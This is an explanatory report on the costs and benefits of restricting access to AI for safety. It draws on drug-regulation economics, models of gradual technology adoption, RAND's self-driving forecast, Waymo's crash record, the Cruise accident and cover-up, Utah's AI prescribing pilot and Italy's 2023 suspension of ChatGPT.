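# Restricting Access to AI for Safety: What It Costs, What It Buys and How Penalties Shape Developers' Conduct

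## What is gained and lost when access to AI is restricted

In AI policy, a restriction is any rule or design choice that denies, delays or weakens access to an AI system to reduce harm. Access covers who may use the system, when, and with which of its abilities. Adoption, by contrast, is how many people or organisations use a system available to them. Companies restrict their own products, and governments restrict them by law or by order. Drug regulators have faced the same trade-off between safety and access for far longer, so much of the measured evidence comes from drug regulation. Economists began to model this trade-off for AI in earnest only around 2023.

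A parent whose child has a fever at two in the morning might ask a chatbot how much paracetamol a child of that weight can have. The chatbot usually gets this right but occasionally gets it wrong, and too much paracetamol can damage the liver. If its developer blocked all questions about doses, some children would avoid an overdose. Many more parents would lose a correct answer when the pharmacy is shut, and some of them would ask another company's chatbot or guess. A few people who had never trusted the product might start using it for other things because the company had shown some care. Whether the block is a good idea depends on how many people are in each group and what happens to them.

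Blocking a topic is only one way to restrict a system. The main forms are:

- Withholding: a developer builds a system and releases it to nobody outside the company.
- Delay: the release comes later, usually after more testing. Under staged permission, the developer or a regulator widens access step by step as evidence of safety accumulates.
- Selected users: the developer gives vetted people an ability that it keeps from the general public. The usual term is trusted access.
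- Blocked topics: anyone may use the system, but a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs) stops whatever it judges risky. A developer can soften this with a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it outright.
- Product rules: a law allows companies to sell a system only if they meet conditions, such as testing, record-keeping or human supervision.
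- Recall: the developer or a government takes away a system that people already use.

Recalling an AI system breaks work that people have already built on it, while people who would have benefited from one that was never released may not know they missed anything.

### Adding up a restriction

The net value of a restriction has four parts:

harm prevented − benefit withheld − harm displaced + adoption gained through trust

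Harm prevented is the harm that people would have suffered, or done to others, with the restricted system. Benefit withheld is the good the system would have done for people who now go without it. Displacement happens when users or harms move to another product or country, and it cancels some of the harm prevented. What remains is close to the system's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Adoption gained through trust is the value to people who now use the product but would have avoided an unrestricted one. Advocates of regulation often assert this gain, which is hard to measure.

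An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Parents ask the chatbot 10,000 questions about doses each month, and each answer saves them time and worry worth $5 on average. Twenty of the answers lead to an overdose, and each overdose costs $5,000. If the company blocks the questions, its reputation for care brings in new users who gain $5,000 a month in total from other uses. Some parents switch to a rival chatbot that makes the same mistakes at the same rate but is clumsier, so its answers are worth only $2 each.

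| Monthly effect of the block | 1,000 parents switch | 9,000 parents switch |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Benefit withheld | −$48,000 | −$32,000 |
| Harm displaced | −$10,000 | −$90,000 |
| Adoption gained through trust | +$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Net value | +$47,000 | −$17,000 |

The block goes from a clear gain to a loss as more parents switch to the rival, breaking even when about 69 per cent do. The loss arises because parents who switch run the same risk as before and get a worse answer. If the rival's answers were just as useful, more switching would only shrink the gain towards the $5,000 that comes from trust. If parents turned instead to a pharmacist's night line that never recommended an overdose, the block would do better as more of them switched.

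### Two errors, and who takes the blame

People who restrict access to AI can mistakenly let a harmful product through, or they can block a safe product or a harmless request. The second mistake is called a false positive. With the same evidence, a stricter threshold produces fewer harmful approvals but more false positives. Only better evidence reduces both. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter will block more harmless people than harmful ones.

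Regulators are criticised more for approving a harmful product than for keeping out a useful one. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the political scientist Seidman quotes the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt. Schmidt said that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise drug approvals in ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. He could not find a single hearing in the agency's whole history into a failure to approve a drug. People injured by a drug can be identified and can testify, while most people who would have done better on a drug that never reached them do not know it. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with power over heart drugs had distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency approved no new heart drug between 1968 and 1972.

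The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that the industry pressed the agency a thousand times harder than consumer groups did. But companies lobby for products they already have, so nobody lobbies for the drugs they never began to develop.

### Peltzman's drug study

Attempts to measure the effects of blocking products go back to the economist Sam Peltzman. Before 1962, a company seeking to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the FDA only that the drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market, but companies had given it to doctors for trials. Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments, which also required companies to prove that a drug worked, removed the time limit and put human trials under FDA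 control. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) examined whether the law had left patients better off.

Peltzman began by counting new chemical entities, drugs made of a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that related the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

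Some of the missing drugs might have been useless, so Peltzman tried to estimate what they were worth. If sales talk had been fooling doctors before 1962, he reasoned, demand for a new drug would fall once they had used it. He compared the first year after launch with the fourth. The new drugs' share of prescriptions in their categories stayed at 8.3 per cent, and their price relative to older drugs fell by about 6 per cent. This suggested that little of the spending on them had been wasted. Hospitals, where expert committees often choose the drugs, bought fewer of the new drugs launched before 1962 at first, but the drugs' share doubled within four years.

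He estimated the benefit lost through reduced innovation at $300 million to $400 million a year, in 1970 terms. Patients lost about another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. The offsetting gain was that less money was wasted on ineffective drugs. He put this saving at $139 million a year on a deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's drug reviews, and at $56 million once he allowed for doctors dropping drugs that disappointed them. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

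Peltzman's calculation counts the benefits withheld but only one kind of harm prevented, wasted money. He covered drug safety in separate work. In a footnote, he allowed that an official check might have increased trust in new drugs, raising demand in a way no company could alone. However, drugs launched after 1962 took 3.9 per cent of their categories in the first year, less than half the earlier share. The calculation also omits displacement, meaning the other treatments patients use while a new one awaits approval. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) argues that cost-benefit analysis of the FDA is incomplete until it counts the unsafe or ineffective treatments outside the agency's control that patients use heavily before an approval.

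Peltzman's counting is the weakest step, because he attributed to the law everything that his equation failed to predict. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies wary whatever Congress did, and safety testing was becoming more elaborate anyway. They compared the United States with Britain, where companies experienced the same science and the same scandal but did not have to prove efficacy formally until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues attributed the entire British decline to causes other than regulation, an assumption that favored the FDA. They still found that the amendments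 had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total rise. Peltzman seems to have been right about the direction of the law's effect but to have overstated its size.

Senators raised a different objection, that sales are a poor measure of a drug's worth because doctors prescribe badly. This has some merit, since Peltzman's measure of benefit depends on the judgement of the doctors who chose the drugs, but the hospital figures and expert reviews give his findings some support.

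### When a sum is not enough

Peltzman's method counts a dollar of lost benefit as equal to a dollar of avoided harm. The FDA replied that it did not know how to put a dollar value on a human life. Seidman points out that one can avoid dollars by weighing injuries from approved drugs against injuries from the lack of other drugs. This still means adding up gains and losses, and the case for it is that the loss is the same whether a child dies for lack of a treatment or because of one. Officials reason this way more than they admit. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia.

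Many people hold instead that causing harm is worse than withholding help. A company whose chatbot recommends an overdose for a child has injured that child, while one whose chatbot declines to answer has left the parent no worse off than before chatbots existed. This view supports a developer's caution about its own product better than it supports a government ban. An official who forbids a willing company to help a willing patient interferes with both, and the patient can reasonably call that causing harm.

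The precautionary principle gives extra weight to irreversible harm. A company can correct a chatbot's bad tax advice, but it cannot take back instructions for a weapon once they are in circulation. Critics usually reply that delay also does permanent harm, since patients die waiting for treatments. So the principle settles whether to restrict access only when one choice would cause most of the irreversible harm.

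Restricting access can be unfair even when it does more good than harm overall, because the people it protects are often not the people it shuts out. In the early 1970s, British doctors could prescribe the heart drug oxprenolol but American doctors could not. The American alternative, propranolol, was unsuitable for some patients with asthma or heart failure, and those patients were worse off because of a restriction meant to protect others. The pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna wanted doctors to make such choices patient by patient. That works when the person who accepts the risk is also the one exposed to it, but it doesn't address cases where somebody uses an AI system to defraud a stranger.

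These positions change how much weight each of the four parts gets, but they don't add a new part. Two people can therefore agree on every figure in the table above and still disagree about whether the block is justified.

### The value of waiting to learn

Delay has a further use when a technology is new and nobody knows how much harm it will do, because it gives time to find out. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have modelled a related choice for self-driving cars. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make the general case for waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*.

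They picture an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or move to a new one that grows faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. A planner acting for everyone should let a sector switch only when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − h)]

The left side is the immediate gain, where N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right side, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot go back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot go back, which is the sum of the old technology's lost output and the damage (δ) in excess of the new one's output. Future amounts are discounted at rate ρ and grow at rate g for the old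 technology and h for the new.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the believed probability that one will ever happen. If μ starts at 20 per cent and the expected wait for any disaster is 20 years, Acemoglu and Lensman's updating rule gives about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40. In their model, sectors therefore adopt the technology gradually, the least dangerous first. In one example, half the sectors could not go back to the old technology and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth favours slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the gains are far in the future. Where the potential damage is small, faster growth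 favours faster adoption.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are, and add that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. Their result also depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its two-period model, wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system yields a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30 per cent chance of also doing harm of 4. Adopting it everywhere has an expected value of −0.2 in the first period, so a planner who could learn nothing would refuse. But full use reveals whether the system is harmful, and the planner withdraws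 it if it is. If it is safe, which is 70 per cent likely, the second period brings a benefit of 1, worth 0.9 today. The expected value over both periods is therefore +0.43, so the planner should adopt the system despite expecting net harm in the first period.

If adoption cannot be reversed, the same gamble is worth −0.38, because a harmful system stays in use. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, planners who expect a net benefit should hold back while they learn, whether they learn from use or in a laboratory. A planner who is only mildly pessimistic may still want a limited trial to learn from it. If adoption is reversible and planners learn in the laboratory, learning gives them no reason to hurry or to wait.

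Gans assumes that one period of full use exposes any harm for certain and that the planner can then stop everything, which is optimistic about slow or scattered harms. Even so, he has a point that some harms are hard to find in a laboratory. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain summary of his paper, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as things that are hard to assess without real deployment. A drug's toxic side effects are easier to assess before release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans advises running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing development. Acemoglu and Lensman name experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future work, so the gap between the two papers is narrower than their conclusions suggest. They differ on whether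 harms show up in testing or only in use, a question of fact whose answer may vary from harm to harm.

### Who pays for the harm

Both models begin with a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses, whereas a company mostly weighs its own. Costs and benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker are called externalities. After an overdose, the chatbot's maker may lose some customers and perhaps a lawsuit, while the family bears the rest of the harm. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost $60,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm, of which the company would have paid $30,000. The testing is worth doing, by the same comparison courts make when they judge negligence, but the company would save $30,000 by skipping it. A company that is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for all the harm it may cause, has even less reason to test. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies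 which count only part of the damage adopt a dangerous technology too early. These companies may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with uses that are profitable but harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

A penalty can correct this if it matches the harm that a company leaves others to bear, and can do damage if it does not. Imagine a maker of hospital software whose product could do 3 units of harm, all of which it would pay for, and a social media platform whose product could do 5 units, of which it would pay for 1. The platform moves first because it expects to pay less. A flat charge on both leaves that order unchanged, and a charge heavy enough to stop the platform also stops the software maker, which already expected to pay for all its harm. Acemoglu and Lensman prove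 that a uniform tax brings about the best outcome only if the companies that do the most harm also bear the most of it. Otherwise, it can help more to let low-harm uses go ahead and make high-harm uses wait until a set date. Penalties based on what a company reports also fall hardest on the company that looks hardest for faults, because it has the most to report. It may respond by looking less, saying less or leaving the market. There is some evidence for withdrawal, at least. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability, though the figure alone does not show whether the inventors who left were the careful ones.

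## Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting for a safer machine

Crashes kill about 40,000 people a year on American roads, and driver error plays a part in more than 90 per cent of crashes. A self-driving car that was safer than human drivers could prevent many of these deaths, so waiting for an even safer one means that more people die in the meantime. Releasing a self-driving car too early can also cause deaths, including those of pedestrians who never chose to ride in it.

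The self-driving cars discussed here are Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning they do all the driving under certain conditions, without human supervision. The hands-free systems in many new private cars are Level 2, and their drivers must stay alert and ready to take over. Most people who ride in Level 4 cars use robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

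### The RAND forecast

In 2017, when developers had only small test fleets with safety drivers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated the harm that waiting for safer self-driving cars would cause. *The Enemy of Good* compared three rules for allowing the cars into public use. The loosest allows them once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The other two require them to be 75 or 90 per cent safer, which some people might consider nearly perfect.

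Their model adds up road deaths year by year. In simplified form, the deaths in one year are

M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

where M is the number of miles that everyone drives, s is the share of those miles in self-driving cars, and h and a are the deaths per mile with human and automated drivers. The government's rule affects when s starts to rise and how fast a falls. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user has to supply: how fast driving would grow without the new cars, how much safer ordinary cars become, how soon and how widely people switch, whether they travel more as a result, how safe the new cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars they already have. The model does not predict any of these. Kalra and Groves therefore ran 500 different futures to see which rule did best across them.

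The effect of waiting depends heavily on how the cars improve. Self-driving software gets better with experience of different roads, weather and traffic, so cars in wide use should improve faster than a few test cars. Under the 10 per cent rule, the cars get that experience on ordinary trips. Developers take longer under the 90 per cent rule because they have to make the cars nearly perfect using test fleets.

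RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and cover 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the government delays sales until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. Adoption is faster, reaching 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but not by enough to make up for the 20-year delay, and the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

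Early release saves more lives in the model mainly because it brings forward the years in which the cars are both very safe and very common. The first cars' 10 per cent safety advantage adds little. With 40,000 deaths a year, cars that covered a tenth of all miles and were 10 per cent safer would save about 400 lives a year, while cars that covered 80 per cent of miles and were 90 per cent safer would save 28,800.

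Over 15 years, the 10 per cent rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all the scenarios. Over 30 years it saved more in every scenario, in many cases by more than half a million lives, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). Waiting saved nearly as many lives only when the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, because the strict rule then caused little delay. Kalra and Groves thought such rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible.

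They still did not recommend the 10 per cent rule. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could bring the industry to a halt and cause the greatest loss of life of all. The model has no input for such a backlash. The report concluded that a middle ground between the 10 per cent rule and near perfection might save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

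### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own count, they were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. They had 0.67 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or roughly 180 in total instead of over 1,000. They were in 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of 58.

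Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and a robotaxi company counts only its own. Police never hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.

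Without the scaling, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also finds 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, a comparison that uses no scaling.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, made their own comparison using crashes that companies reported to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that these included 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places.

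| Waymo compared with human drivers | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All cities studied | −68% | −82% |
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

San Francisco's result differs from those of the other cities. IIHS counted crashes that only damaged property as well as those that hurt people. For injury crashes alone, its overall reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's, so robotaxis may be far better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding property damage. The San Francisco result also depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury rate there is slightly higher than in Phoenix, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high, partly because it is weighted towards dense districts. The sample is also small, with 64 crashes across four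 cities and very few of them in Austin.

### What the comparison leaves out

Crash rates per mile don't account for extra driving. Robotaxis drive empty between fares, and cheap or pleasant rides may tempt people to travel more. Suppose, for illustration, that four in every ten miles are driven empty. Waymo's injury crashes per mile with a passenger would then be about 1.1 per million, still 70 per cent below the benchmark, and people would have to travel more than three times as far to cancel the gain. But if a car is only 10 per cent safer, an 11 per cent rise in driving would cancel the gain. Extra driving is therefore a serious objection to RAND's loosest rule but a minor concern given Waymo's present record.

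The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, while every Waymo car is fairly new, so part of the difference may come from the car and not the software. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a comparison with drivers of the newest cars, made with the insurer Swiss Re and based on other people's injury and damage claims. Attentive, sober drivers in new cars would be the hardest test, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow.

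IIHS was most critical of the data. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how many miles they drive. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, and the others do not. The institute found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival that General Motors (GM) owned, and could not tell whether that was many or few. Its president, David Harkey, said that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo's serious-injury figure is also incomplete, because it relies on police reports, and a case stays "unknown" if Waymo cannot get the report before publishing.

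Finally, RAND forecast deaths, which are rare. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about one person dies for every 80 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is safer than that by any margin, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death, or about 380 million with one. Waymo took six years of public service to drive 271 million miles. There is strong evidence on injuries, but evidence on deaths is only starting to accumulate.

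### Looking back on the forecast

The early, widespread use of self-driving cars in RAND's first scenario never happened. Nobody could buy one in 2020, and all of Waymo's driverless miles together come to less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year.

By 2021 to 2024, after a few tens of millions of miles, Waymo's cars already had about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the reduction has stayed near that level since. This comes close to rapid improvement without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves called implausible. The result comes from a few warm cities and excludes freeways, and Waymo was learning from a public service as well as from tests. Still, it suggests that a developer can learn from a few hundred cars on real streets much of what RAND expected to require millions.

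Permission was also only one of the limits on adoption. Phoenix has had a driverless service since 2020, but in May 2023 Waymo still had only 10,000 rides a week across all its cities. By April 2025 it had 250,000, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Expanding a robotaxi service takes money and time even where the law allows it, so a strict rule would have delayed far fewer miles than in RAND's scenarios. A fast roll-out could save the 1.1 million lives, but regulatory approval alone can't bring one about.

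None of this justifies the 75 per cent rule. Waymo had to drive tens of millions of miles on public roads to show that its cars were far safer than human drivers. If a regulator had demanded that proof before allowing any driving there, Waymo could never have provided it.

### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't detect this because of an error in its map. The car dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped only because the software registered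 a wheel fault, caused by one wheel spinning on her leg. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver in a Nissan started the crash, and Cruise's first concern was to make that clear. Shortly before 1 am the company issued a statement that blamed the Nissan and did not mention the dragging. The staff responsible for the statement said they did not yet know about it. At 3:45 am a senior safety engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again after the impact, and by morning more than 100 employees knew. The chief executive and the head of communications discussed correcting the statement or giving the media the full video, but did neither. Later that day engineers asked about grounding the fleet, and the company's leaders refused.

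On the morning after the accident, Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the car drag the woman, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport departments, and the officials noticed the dragging and asked about it.

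Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA that day, although the form asked for post-crash details. It left the dragging out again in a follow-up ten days after the accident, because nobody had told the paralegal who submitted it to add that detail. The company did send NHTSA the full video on the first day. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped all its driving nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive and nine others left, including senior people in its legal, government affairs and safety teams.

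The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, interviewing 88 people and reading more than 200,000 documents. In findings that Cruise published, the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead officials in the briefings. The criminal case was about the written report. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise paid $500,000 and agreed to three years of supervision in return for a suspended prosecution. NHTSA fined the company another $1.5 million, KSFO reported.

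A month later GM stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxis. It had put more than $10 billion into the company since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) attributed the decision to the time and money that expansion would take and to an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the accident.

The Cruise case is the best evidence in the field that unsafe access destroys adoption, but it is imperfect evidence. A regulator, rather than a loss of riders, took the cars off the road. The business was already losing money, and GM might have given up on it without any accident. But the suspension came just as Cruise's main rival was growing fastest, which must have made it harder to meet the competition GM complained of. The $2 million in fines mattered far less than the loss of the permits and of GM's patience.

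Kalra feared a backlash that would stop the whole industry. It didn't come, though it could have. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) used the suspension to renew the city's call for the state to reverse the expansion of all robotaxis, including Waymo's. Waymo kept driving, and the Bay Area now accounts for 82.4 million of its miles. The riders Cruise lost could move to a company with a better record, and this displacement made people safer.

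Cruise's earlier record had given little warning. The woman was the first pedestrian injured in more than 5 million miles of its driving. Waymo's human benchmark implies that average drivers would injure one or two pedestrians over that distance, so a safe car and a mediocre one could both have produced that record.

Cruise was penalized mostly for what it did after the crash. A full account on the first morning would have revealed a serious but fixable software fault in a crash that someone else had started. Some worry that penalties make developers disclose less, and Cruise's managers, who felt that the media were treating them unfairly, had a reason to leave things out. A regulator can counter this by punishing a concealed fault much more heavily than a reported one.

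### Public trust and the cities

Americans are still wary of self-driving cars. The share who would trust one was 15 per cent in 2022, 9 per cent in 2024 and 13 per cent in 2025, according to figures from the motoring association AAA reported in Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. The low point came after the Cruise accident, but three readings are too few to show that the accident caused it. The latest survey covered only 888 people, so the recovery may be chance. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps* (June 2026) reported that more people knew about the cars but confidence had not kept pace.

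People who have ridden in a self-driving car tend to view the cars more favourably. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Among the 7 per cent who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72 per cent would be comfortable riding alone in one, against 21 per cent of everyone else. Some of that gap must exist because nervous people avoid riding in them. A survey by the research company Cox Automotive gives slightly better evidence of the effect of the ride itself, because it asked riders whether their opinion had changed. According to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), 83 per cent said it had improved.

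Cox also found that 64 per cent of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. RAND's 10 per cent rule would not satisfy them, which supports the middle ground that Kalra and Groves ended with. Waymo's figures probably would, if people knew and believed them. But its good record has not persuaded most people in Los Angeles County, where it has driven 67 million miles. A University of Southern California survey found that only 5 per cent of residents had recently used a robotaxi and most doubted the cars' safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

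A city's permission is also only loosely tied to its residents' trust. London's transport authority licensed robotaxis in August 2026, although 73 per cent of Britons would be uncomfortable riding in one, the highest figure among eight countries in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Their main worry was jobs, which crash statistics cannot address. San Francisco's government wanted far tighter limits but could not impose them, because in California the state decides. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and that people who had ridden in self-driving cars wanted this as much as those who had not.

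### When early release makes sense

RAND's argument works for cars because a single crash hurts only a few people, somebody almost always notices it, and the developer can then correct the fault in every car. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, the chance that society cannot go back is close to zero. California, for example, took Cruise's driverless service off the road in a day. Early use therefore brings both benefits and information, and waiting to learn has little value.

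Even for cars, these conditions do not hold automatically. Regulators see crashes only because the law makes companies report them, and Cruise showed that a company can file the required report and still leave out the main fact. Harms are small only while they are independent. Human drivers make separate mistakes, but all 950 cars that Cruise recalled had the same flaw, and a cyberattack could strike a whole fleet in one night. This risk is tolerable with a few thousand robotaxis on the road, but it would be different in kind if self-driving cars drove 80 per cent of all miles, as in RAND's scenarios, and the model does not include it.

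Many AI systems do not meet the conditions. A chatbot that might give out weapon instructions could cause enormous harm that goes unnoticed until it is too late, and its developer could not take the instructions back. RAND's result therefore does not support releasing such a chatbot early.

Granting permission in stages is a practical way to get the benefits of early use while keeping the harm small. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. The state can also return a company to an earlier stage, as it did in 2023 when it left Cruise with only the permit to test with a safety driver. That permit would have let the company keep learning and work toward regaining the others.

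Utah is using the same idea for medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may now prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions, where a doctor had chosen the drug originally.

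Acne creams meet RAND's conditions well. A bad choice usually means irritated skin, which the patient can see and end by stopping the cream. Letting doctors step back after 500 patients would be too early for anything more dangerous. If doctors find no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 500 clean cases it could still be 0.6 per cent. An error that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 500. That hardly matters for a cream, but a state that wanted an AI to start patients on heart drugs would need thousands of checked prescriptions before it let doctors step back.

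## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority, usually called the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users from its chatbot, ChatGPT, the next day and let them back in on 28 April, after changing the service. The Garante used privacy law because OpenAI needed no permit to offer ChatGPT in Italy. California, by contrast, could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road in a day because they needed a state permit.

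For those four weeks, Italians lost access to ChatGPT while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Because the reasons for the ban were unrelated to the economy, economists could treat it as a natural experiment and compare people with and without access.

### The order and its grounds

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have revealed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of this from the press and began an investigation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU had not yet adopted its AI Act.

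The grounds for the order went well beyond the bug. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four findings:

- OpenAI did not inform people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and the GDPR requires accuracy.
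- OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but it did nothing to check users' ages.

The training data affected people who had never opened ChatGPT. In the decision that closed its investigation, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante counted 1.8 million monthly Italian users in March 2023 but reasoned that the training data might cover the whole population. The bug, by contrast, might have exposed the data of 440 Italians.

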